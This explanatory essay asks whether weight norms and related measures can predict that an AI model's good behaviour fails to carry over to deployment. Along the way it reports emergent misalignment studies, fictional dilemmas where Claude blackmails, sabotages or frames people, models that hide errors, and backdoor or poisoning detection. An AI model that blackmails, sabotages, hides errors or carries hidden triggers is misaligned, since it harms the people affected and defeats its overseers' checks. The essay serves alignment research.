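Nakai and colleagues mention ATC, a confidence method by Garg and colleagues, but didn't compare it with their own measures. ATC sets a confidence threshold using held-back examples from the training distribution. If the network gets 6% of these examples wrong, the threshold is the confidence level that 6% of them fall below. The estimated error on deployment inputs is the share of them that fall below the same threshold.

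This works if the network becomes less confident when it starts making mistakes. The shortcut network from the earlier example is wrong every time at deployment, but its outputs are as large as in training. Its confidence hasn't changed, so the method would estimate an error of zero.

Comparing the answers of different networks can catch some of these cases without labels. When two networks answer the same question differently, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. In the example, the shortcut network and the intended one disagree on every deployment input, so at least one of them is wrong on at least half of those inputs. The best and worst copies of BERT, which got 66.2% and 0% of the swapped sentences right, must have disagreed on at least 66.2% of them.

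However, disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. And if all the networks have learned the same shortcut, they will agree and all be wrong. Training more copies helps only if training sometimes finds a different rule.

Labels remove most of these difficulties. With 100 labelled inputs drawn at random from deployment, a developer can estimate the error rate to within about 10 percentage points, whatever the network has learned and whatever its norm is. This is enough to find a network that fails on a third of its inputs. Rare failures need a larger sample, because if a model fails on one input in 1,000, 100 random inputs have about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

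## Is failed transfer of aligned behaviour a problem of excess capacity?

Capacity measures come from the theory of overfitting. They could warn that a model's good behaviour won't carry over to deployment if that failure is itself a kind of overfitting. The argument would go like this:

1. A model that behaves well in training and badly in deployment has overfitted its training data.
2. Models overfit when they use more capacity than the intended behaviour requires.
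3. A norm of the weights measures how much capacity a model uses.
4. An unusually large norm is therefore a warning of bad behaviour in deployment.

The problem with the argument is that "overfitted" has two senses. In the loose sense, a model overfits whenever it learns something that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. Bad behaviour in deployment is then overfitting almost by definition, but we can't conclude anything about capacity from that. The argument only works with the strict sense, memorizing chance details of the training examples, which takes extra capacity and produces a generalization gap.

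### Competent agents without a generalization gap

Agents that learn the wrong goal don't fit the strict sense. In the best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

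The agent had not memorized its training levels, since it got through newly generated levels competently and collected the reward when the coin was in the usual place. Running to the end of the level is a general rule, and possibly a simpler one than running to the coin, because the agent doesn't have to recognize coins. The same is true of Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed its partner instead of visiting the spheres in the right order. Neither agent needed extra capacity to learn the wrong rule, and in the earlier shortcut example the wrong rule had the smaller path-norm.

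Langosco and colleagues made the CoinRun failure much rarer by placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. This changed which rules fitted the data without changing the network's capacity.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Language models can also learn a rule that is too general. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, for example proposing that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model trained on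 these examples did not show the broad misbehaviour.

A model that had merely memorized the flawed code would have kept behaving normally elsewhere. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, in which memorization, if anything, limited the spread of misbehaviour. Training repeatedly on about four examples of bad medical advice could produce a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, although it did so less often than a model trained on thousands of examples. With five examples, the misbehaviour sometimes spread to other topics.

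Restricting capacity doesn't prevent the problem either. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable matrix to some of them. The matrix's rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. Turner and colleagues got broad misalignment from a rank-1 matrix in a single layer, and even from a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal values. It's hard to see how fine-tuning could give a model much less capacity to learn something new.

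One hypothesis is that the problem is too little capacity rather than too much, since a tightly constrained change may only be able to alter the model's behaviour crudely and in every context. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from FAR.AI, tests this by varying the rank of the change. Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks, where the constraint almost disappears, so the constraint can't be the whole explanation. The results were noisy, and the rule for discarding incoherent answers may have distorted them.

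### The broad solution has the smaller norm

A model could fit bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general or only about medicine. Turner and colleagues forced a 48-layer language model to learn the narrow solution so they could find out why training tends to produce the general one.

Training the model to give bad advice only on medical questions was surprisingly hard. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other topics didn't help much. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data, and with less than that it learned neither kind of misbehaviour well. When training also penalised changes to the model's answers in other domains, it gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers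 to the general questions.

The researchers compared the two solutions for a steering vector, a rank-1 matrix and a rank-32 matrix. They scaled the added weights up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the broad solution's lowest loss. The narrow solution was also sharper, meaning its loss rose faster when they added noise to the weights. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

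An alarm based on high norm or on sharpness would therefore wrongly raise more concern about the narrow model than about the broadly misaligned one.

In reply to readers, the researchers suggest why the broad solution might fit better. A narrow model has to identify a question as medical before it gives bad advice, and the loss is very high on the medical questions it misses. If it gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9 on 95% of questions, but only 0.001 on the 5% that it fails to identify as medical, its average cross-entropy is about 0.45. A broadly misaligned model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22, even though it does slightly worse on most questions. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the model has such an easily accessible notion of general badness.

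These results are limited evidence about norms. The researchers measured the ordinary size of the added weights, not a path-norm, and they compared two misaligned models with each other. A model fine-tuned on good medical advice might need an even smaller change than either, since the original model already gives good advice. In that case, a larger norm would indicate that fine-tuning had altered something, but teaching the model a new language or writing style would also increase the norm.

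An alarm would also have to measure the change in the weights rather than the whole model. If the change has 1% of the L2 norm of the original weights and is orthogonal to them, the norm of the whole model rises by only 0.005%.

Comparing outputs works better here. The broad solution changed the weights less than the narrow solution did, but its answers differed from the original model's by about twice as much, on both medical and general questions, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities).

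### Which way the weights moved, and from what data

The direction of the weight change may be more informative than its size. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets moves the weights in fairly similar directions. If that held generally, one could check whether the weights had moved in a known bad direction.

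In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found exceptions when they looked at the models' internal values instead of their weights. The misalignment directions for models trained on bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice even made it more misaligned.

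They had more success using distance from the fine-tuning data. Using the model's internal values before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 test prompts were from the centre of that data. Prompts closer to the centre drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation probably overstates how well the method would work for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

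In the earlier argument about steepness, inputs further from the training data were riskier. Here the risk is greatest close to the fine-tuning data, because the model's bad behaviour spreads from what it learned there. The format of the data also matters, since presenting the same content as code instead of advice or chat cut the misalignment rate by about half.

Other superficial features of the data, such as answer length, can be just as important. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. Researchers who compare the norms of aligned and misaligned models could easily end up measuring the effect of answer length.

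### What made good behaviour carry over

Developers mostly face the opposite problem, in which the good behaviour they train into a model stays narrow. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Then they fine-tuned it on different data and tested it again.

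| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resemble the test least, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

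These results don't suggest that excess capacity is the cause. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether later training had rewarded the bad behaviour or had generalized badly, and concluded that gaps in safety training were the main cause. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, without the tools an autonomous agent uses. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AI. Training on new stories about well-behaved AI reduced the bad behaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

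The results don't fit a simple distance rule either. If good behaviour spread only to nearby situations, the training dilemmas should have worked better than the advice.

A test of whether a norm could have distinguished the better datasets should compare models trained on equal amounts of data, because longer training tends to move the weights further. When the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements, the results were similar. It is not known whether the weights of those models also differ in norm. Overfitting theory gives no clear reason to expect the better model to have the smaller norm. Fuller explanations may well require a larger change to the weights than simple refusals do.

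One result looks more like overfitting. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey still wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If narrow good behaviour requires a larger norm than broad good behaviour, a norm might help predict failed transfer after all.

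### What memorization costs

The best evidence that memorization requires a larger norm comes from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then learns the general rule after much more training. A typical task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a competition between two mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that computes the rule. Larger outputs for the correct answer lower the cross-entropy loss, while weight decay penalizes larger weights, so training gradually strengthens whichever mechanism produces larger outputs for the same norm. Memorization needs more norm for each new example, but the norm needed to compute the rule doesn't grow with the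 number of examples. Above some critical amount of data, the rule needs less norm than memorization to produce the same outputs. If the rule is also slower to learn, the network memorizes first and later switches to the rule.

The researchers measured separately the norm needed to memorize and the norm needed to apply the rule. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed a larger norm to produce outputs of the same size, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The researchers also predicted from their theory that a network could go back to memorizing. When they took networks that had learned the rule and continued training them on a small enough part of the data, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero.

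*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) adds that the delay before generalization grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the memorizing solution's squared norm to the general solution's. Over 293 training runs, the correlation was 0.91. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) applies a similar theory to networks that abandon shortcuts. The theory could only help with shortcuts that have a larger norm than the general solution, since weight decay does not favour replacing a lower-norm shortcut with a higher-norm solution.

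Still, the norm doesn't provide a reliable threshold even in these small tasks. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Khanh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) found that networks learning addition modulo 59 generalized when their norm had fallen to about 55, whatever share of the data they trained on. But this value ranged from 49 to 63 depending on the strength of weight decay, and from 42 to 67 as the modulus rose from 29 to 97. When the researchers held the norm at other values throughout training, the networks still generalized, but the norm affected how long they took. According to the paper's formula, a 10% higher norm roughly doubles that time. Layer normalization weakened this connection because the size of the weights no longer set the size of the outputs.

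In other experiments, the L2 norm rises as networks generalize. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports a continuous rise in networks trained without weight decay, and *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports a rise when training penalized the L1 norm instead. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, which depends on how large each update is relative to the weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a control with matched norms and found that a change in the network's internal representation was a better sign than the norm that generalization was about to begin.

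Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient mechanisms. Low-norm rules would then be common even without an explicit penalty, though not all of them would be the intended rule. These tasks also all test networks on sums left out of training from the same table, so they concern the ordinary generalization gap. An agent that runs to the end of the level has already passed that kind of test.

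### Rules with exceptions

In both the grokking results and the medical-advice experiments, one general rule usually had a smaller norm than a list of cases or a rule with a condition attached. A large norm may therefore be a sign that a model has learned its trained behaviour narrowly. Narrow learning is safer when the trained behaviour is giving bad medical advice, but more dangerous when it is honesty.

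This suggests a more limited warning. If training a model to behave well changes its weights a lot relative to the change in its behaviour, developers could treat that as a sign that the good behaviour depends on some condition, such as the situation resembling the training dilemmas. The same idea might apply to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave.

However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a difficult case for this proposal. Turner and colleagues needed a penalty to keep bad behaviour narrow, whereas Sonnet 4.5's improvement stayed fairly narrow without one. If broad good behaviour had required a lower norm and had fitted the training dilemmas at least as well, training would probably have moved towards it. Perhaps the narrow solution had the lower norm, because the model already behaved well in most conversations and needed correcting in only one kind of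 situation. If so, checking for a high norm would not detect that the model's good behaviour fails to transfer.

A rare exception may also add too little to a capacity measure to be noticed. In the grokking experiments, memorization was the more efficient solution when there were few examples, and a backdoor may need only one trigger. Varma and colleagues add that realistic models contain many mechanisms that each contribute part of the behaviour, so the efficiency of any one of them isn't well defined.

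More detailed comparisons of weights avoid some of these problems. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares what makes each neuron fire, and what it adds to the output, before and after fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with backdoors or emergent misalignment. A norm adds all those changes together, so it can't be used to tell a neuron that responds to a secret trigger from one that responds to French.

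## How could a norm-based warning be tested on language models?

To test a norm-based warning on language models, researchers first have to choose a norm, because the path-norm has no exact definition for attention. The possible substitutes differ in whether they stay the same when weights are rescaled without changing the model's outputs, and in whether they can be compared across models of different sizes.

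### Substitutes for the path-norm

The easiest substitute is to add up the norms of the separate weight matrices, as Nakai and colleagues did for image classifiers. But this total depends on how the weights are scaled. An attention head sets how much each position counts by multiplying "query" values by "key" values. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by any positive number and dividing its key weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. If the squared weights in each matrix sum to 100, a factor of 10 raises their total from 200 to 10,001. The same rescaling works for a head's value and output weights, and for two of the three matrices in SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward layer in many recent models.

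Multiplying the paired matrices together before taking the norm solves this problem for attention. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a wider family of changes, in which an invertible matrix multiplies a head's output weights and its inverse multiplies the value weights. These changes also leave the product unchanged. But larger models have more and larger matrices, so it's still unclear how to compare their norms with those of smaller models.

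If all the models are fine-tuned copies of one base model, we can measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights. The copies share a common scale, although rescaling one of them could make its distance from the base model arbitrarily large. The choice of norm also matters, because two norms can rank the same copies in opposite orders. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of two models with 7 and 8 billion weights spread the change over roughly 385 and 345 directions, while LoRA confined a comparable amount of change to no more directions than its rank. Suppose two changes both have an L2 norm of 1, one spread evenly over 385 directions and the other over 16. The largest stretching factor is about 0.05 for the first and 0.25 for the second, but the sum of the stretching factors (the nuclear norm) is about 20 for the first and 4 for the second.

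For LoRA, the natural choice is the norm of the whole update. LoRA stores this update as the product of two small matrices, so the norms of the separate matrices have the same rescaling problem as queries and keys. But even the norm of the whole update doesn't account for the data, and *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) notes that a direction's effect depends on both its strength and which inputs activate it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety depends on a small set of sensitive directions, and that fine-tuning can turn towards them even if it starts out moving elsewhere. If so, a small update in those directions could do more harm than a large one in others.

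The path-metric is an option for the feed-forward layers between attention layers, if they use ReLU. It limits how much fine-tuning can change such a layer's output. The theorem by Gonon and colleagues requires that no weight changes sign, and fine-tuning will probably flip some weights that are close to zero. One way around this is to construct an intermediate layer, in which each weight takes whichever of its two values is closer to zero, or becomes zero if the signs differ. The theorem then applies between the intermediate layer and each of the other two, and adding the two limits gives

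path-norm before + path-norm after − 2 × path-norm of the intermediate layer.

For example, suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 1 and 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. After fine-tuning, they are 1.2, −0.1 and 1.9, so the intermediate weights are 1, 0 and 1.9. For inputs between −1 and 1, the limit on the change in output is 2.2 + 2.47 − 2 × 1.9 = 0.87, and the largest actual change is 0.67. The limit covers only one layer. It is only approximate for GELU, and it doesn't apply to SwiGLU, which multiplies two of its internal values together.

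| Substitute | Does it survive rescaling? | Can it compare models of different sizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of separate matrices | No | No |
| Norms of paired attention matrices, multiplied together | Yes, within each pair | No |
| Size of the fine-tuning change | No, but copies of one model share a scale | Only roughly, after dividing by the base model's norm |
| Norm of the LoRA update | Yes, between its two small matrices, but not if the base model is rescaled | Only roughly, as above |
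| Path-metric limit for ReLU layers | Yes, if both versions are rescaled alike | No, it tends to grow with width |

A trial on copies of one base model avoids the problem in the last column.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, is an alternative measure from singular learning theory, which studies how far a network's weights can move without raising its loss. The weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the trained network's form a region, and as ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds 1/2 to λ, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds 1/4, and one with no effect on the loss adds nothing. If a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is (u + v)², only their sum affects the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of the 1 it would be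 if the loss rose with the square of the distance in both directions.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change the coefficient, because it stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. But estimates of the coefficient can depend on scale. Researchers estimate it by repeatedly adding noise to the weights while pulling them back towards low loss and towards their trained values, and then measuring the average rise in loss. The pull towards the trained values uses ordinary distance, which changes when the weights are rescaled.

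In theory, Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low coefficient. If two solutions fit n examples equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, it favours the one with the lower coefficient by a factor of roughly n, or about a million to one for a million examples. Ordinary training may not follow this rule exactly.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, applied the idea to the networks that Li and colleagues had trained on parentheses, some of which had learned to count them and others to check their nesting. They added training strings that nested properly except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. Both rules reject these strings. The coefficient, measured on the new data, rose substantially for networks that checked nesting but hardly changed for those that counted. The theory therefore predicted that new networks would learn to count, and all 100 that Wang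 and Murfet trained did. A second set of strings was meant to raise the coefficient for the counting networks. It lowered the coefficient for all the networks instead, most of all for those that checked nesting, and more of the newly trained networks then learned to check nesting.

This result comes closer to providing a warning than any path-norm result has, because the measurements used only strings on which both rules agree. But Wang and Murfet chose the strings by comparing networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings they already knew, which a developer who doesn't know the unwanted rule couldn't do.

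A high coefficient isn't necessarily a bad sign either. In a simple grid world, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that the coefficient rose sharply as the agent's policy improved. The paper connects this to goal misgeneralization, since training may settle on a simpler but less aligned policy, which an alarm for high complexity would miss.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) also estimated the coefficient for the larger Pythia language models and found that the estimates closely followed how far the models could be compressed. However, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the standard estimate with its usual settings did not describe the trained Pythia-1B model, because the noise moved each weight by several times its own size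 and changed the model's predictions. A pull towards the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left almost no information from the data. They instead limited the noise to a region where predictions stayed the same and measured 144 parts of the model at 154 points in training. Changes in the curvature of the loss around a part were moderately correlated with changes in how much the model relied on that part to match brackets (a median rank correlation of 0.51), but much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

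None of these experiments tested whether the coefficient predicts aligned behaviour. The closest work is probably *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses related tools to reduce biases in the reward models that score answers during training.

### The log-alignment ratio

The log-alignment ratio measures how well a weight matrix lines up with the values it receives. For a matrix W with n inputs and a batch of input values X, it is

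log_n( size of WX / (size of W × size of X) ),

where size means the root mean square of the entries. Multiplying W by a constant has no effect, because the constant cancels. The ratio is about 0.5 when weights and inputs are unrelated, and 1 when both are concentrated on a single shared direction. If they share k directions equally, k = n^(2(1 − ratio)). With 128 inputs, a ratio of 0.65 corresponds to about 30 directions and 0.72 to about 15.

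*A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* computed this ratio for the unembedding matrix of small transformers learning 12 arithmetic and algebraic tasks. The ratio was lower when a network had only memorized its examples than when it had learned the general rule. The final ratio was above 0.65 on the eight tasks where the networks eventually generalized, and 0.65 or lower on the four where they didn't.

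The researchers then trained ten language models with 3 billion weights each. Each model trained on 2 billion tokens, drawn from a dataset of 200 million to 100 billion tokens. Models with small datasets saw the same text many times, and five of the ten overfitted. The ratio fell faster in these five as they approached overfitting. Between steps 4,000 and 5,000 with the Adam optimizer, it fell about 15 times as fast with the smallest dataset as with the largest. The difference between a model's ratio and that of the model with the largest dataset also closely followed the generalization gap.

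Unlike a path-norm, the ratio takes little compute to calculate for a transformer, and it has worked at a fairly large scale. But it needs a comparison model that isn't overfitting, and the evidence is only correlational. The experiments didn't test aligned behaviour, and because all the validation text came from the same source as the training text, they tested for memorization rather than for a general but unwanted rule.

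### Reading the weights for signs of trouble

Several experiments from 2026 look for bad behaviour in a model's weights more directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra read the raw weights of small language models and tried to pick out a poisoned one. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the poison was mixed in throughout training, but in only 7 when the poison was added by later fine-tuning, which changes the weights less. Such models could often identify the suspicious network, but not what it did.

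Judging a model alone is harder. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. The language model flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models. It often found the changed output, but reported a backdoor only when it also found the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 21 clean models, but a method with a 13% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

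Other methods learn from many examples how to interpret a model's weights. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes networks that account for the rescalings above and can detect whether someone has fine-tuned a model and which weights changed. This is useful for auditing, but most fine-tuning is harmless.

A model's internal values can also help predict which questions will draw bad answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded these values on test questions before fine-tuning the model on harmful data. The values explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how aligned the answers were after fine-tuning. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also tries to predict side effects before fine-tuning. In one case, it correctly predicted that an unintended behaviour would become more common, but it predicted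 a rate of 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%. A method like this might rank datasets by risk, but a fixed threshold would be unreliable.

Both predict the effects of harmful or tainted data. It would be harder to use norms to predict which models, all trained to behave well, will stop doing so in new situations. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

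### A trial with 600 copies

The design of the parentheses experiment is well suited to a fair test of a norm-based warning, because its networks behaved differently only on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 transformers that turned statements into questions. Given "the dog that can swim will bark", a model might move the first auxiliary verb ("can") to the front, or the one in the main clause ("will"). Attention patterns on familiar sentences again helped predict which rule a model would use.

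They also showed that attention patterns added information beyond the training settings. A norm should have to add such information too, because weight decay, one of those settings, directly affects norms. In their experiment, weight decay favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two, so the direction of its effect depended on the number of layers.

To test the warning on aligned behaviour, researchers could fine-tune 600 copies of one language model to admit their mistakes in ordinary chat. The copies would differ in their random seeds and training examples. Some datasets would explain why honesty matters, and others would only give examples of honest behaviour. Varying the seeds alone might not make the copies different enough, because Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less in larger models. The trial would keep only copies that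 were about equally honest on new chat prompts.

The researchers would then give each copy held-out tasks of a different kind, such as operating software tools in situations where hiding an error would help it finish the job. They might count a copy as failing if it hid errors in more than 5% of these tasks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) supports scoring several behaviours separately, because models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. A model that has become less capable can also look misaligned when it doesn't know the answer, so the trial should include tasks of similar difficulty with nothing to hide.

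Zhang and Louis found that the path-norm is sensitive to training settings, so a test needs to control them carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that models that fitted harmful data more closely usually became more misaligned. A norm might therefore appear to predict failure only because it reflects how long or how hard a model was trained. Comparing copies with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps, and with similar training loss, would rule out much of this confounding.

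The researchers would use half of the copies to choose a measure, a threshold and which side of the threshold counts as dangerous. One candidate measure is the size of the weight change relative to the change in the model's answers. The side matters because broadly misaligned models had smaller weight changes than narrowly misaligned ones in the medical-advice experiments. The researchers would publish these choices before testing the other 300 copies.

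If 60 of those 300 fail and the warning catches around 80% of the failures, the trial can estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. The computing time seems manageable. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), fine-tuning a model on 4,100 examples took between 20 and 75 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, 600 copies would take 200 to 750 hours of processor time, not counting the tests.

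The norm also has to predict failure better than simpler methods that take about as much effort. The most obvious is to test each copy on a few dozen tasks that differ somewhat from the training prompts but aren't among the held-out tasks. Another is to use the results of similar models. *FailureScope* (2026) used the record of the most similar model to predict which tasks a model would fail. It gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote among models.

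The baselines should include answer length. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves. A rule based only on the length of the finished response detected this almost perfectly, but none of the simple rules they tried was much better than random alarms at warning before the repetition began. A norm that predicts failure in the trial should likewise be tested on the decision it is meant to inform, whether to deploy a model.

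### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an alarm is right 80% of the time, both for models that will fail and for models that won't. Among the 300 test copies, it would flag 48 of the 60 failing ones and 48 of the 240 good ones, so half of the flagged copies would fail. But the trial deliberately includes many failures. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 models fail in practice:

| | Will fail | Won't fail | Total |
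|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Now only 16 of the 212 flagged models fail, or 7.5%, although the alarm is as accurate as before. Rejecting every flagged model would discard 196 good ones. For half of the flagged models to be real failures, the alarm would have to catch the same 16 failures but flag only 16 good models, which means a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% instead of 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 good models without a false alarm.

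An alarm like this could still help decide which models to test thoroughly. Testing the 212 flagged models would cover 16 of the 20 failures, while testing 212 models at random would cover about four. The unflagged models would fail less often than average, at a rate of about 0.5% instead of 2%, but four of them would still fail, so they would need other tests too.

### If developers train against the measure

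A measure that passes the trial may stop working once developers try to lower it. The sum of the separate matrix norms is an extreme case, because balancing the query and key weights can reduce it without changing any of the model's answers. Norms that are unaffected by rescaling are harder to game, but not impossible. For example, *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* describes a way to redistribute the strength of a LoRA update among its directions after training while keeping its nuclear norm fixed. This changes the model's behaviour, but a warning based on the nuclear norm wouldn't detect it.

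Selection can cause the same problem without deliberate cheating. If a team trains 50 versions and releases the one with the lowest norm, it may pick a version whose norm is low for reasons unrelated to good behaviour. Penalising the norm during training can even change which rule the model learns, as weight decay did in the parentheses experiment.

In a second round of the trial, researchers could train new copies of the model with a penalty on the chosen measure and test them on the same held-out tasks. If these copies have lower norms but fail just as often, developers should use the measure only for monitoring, not in training.
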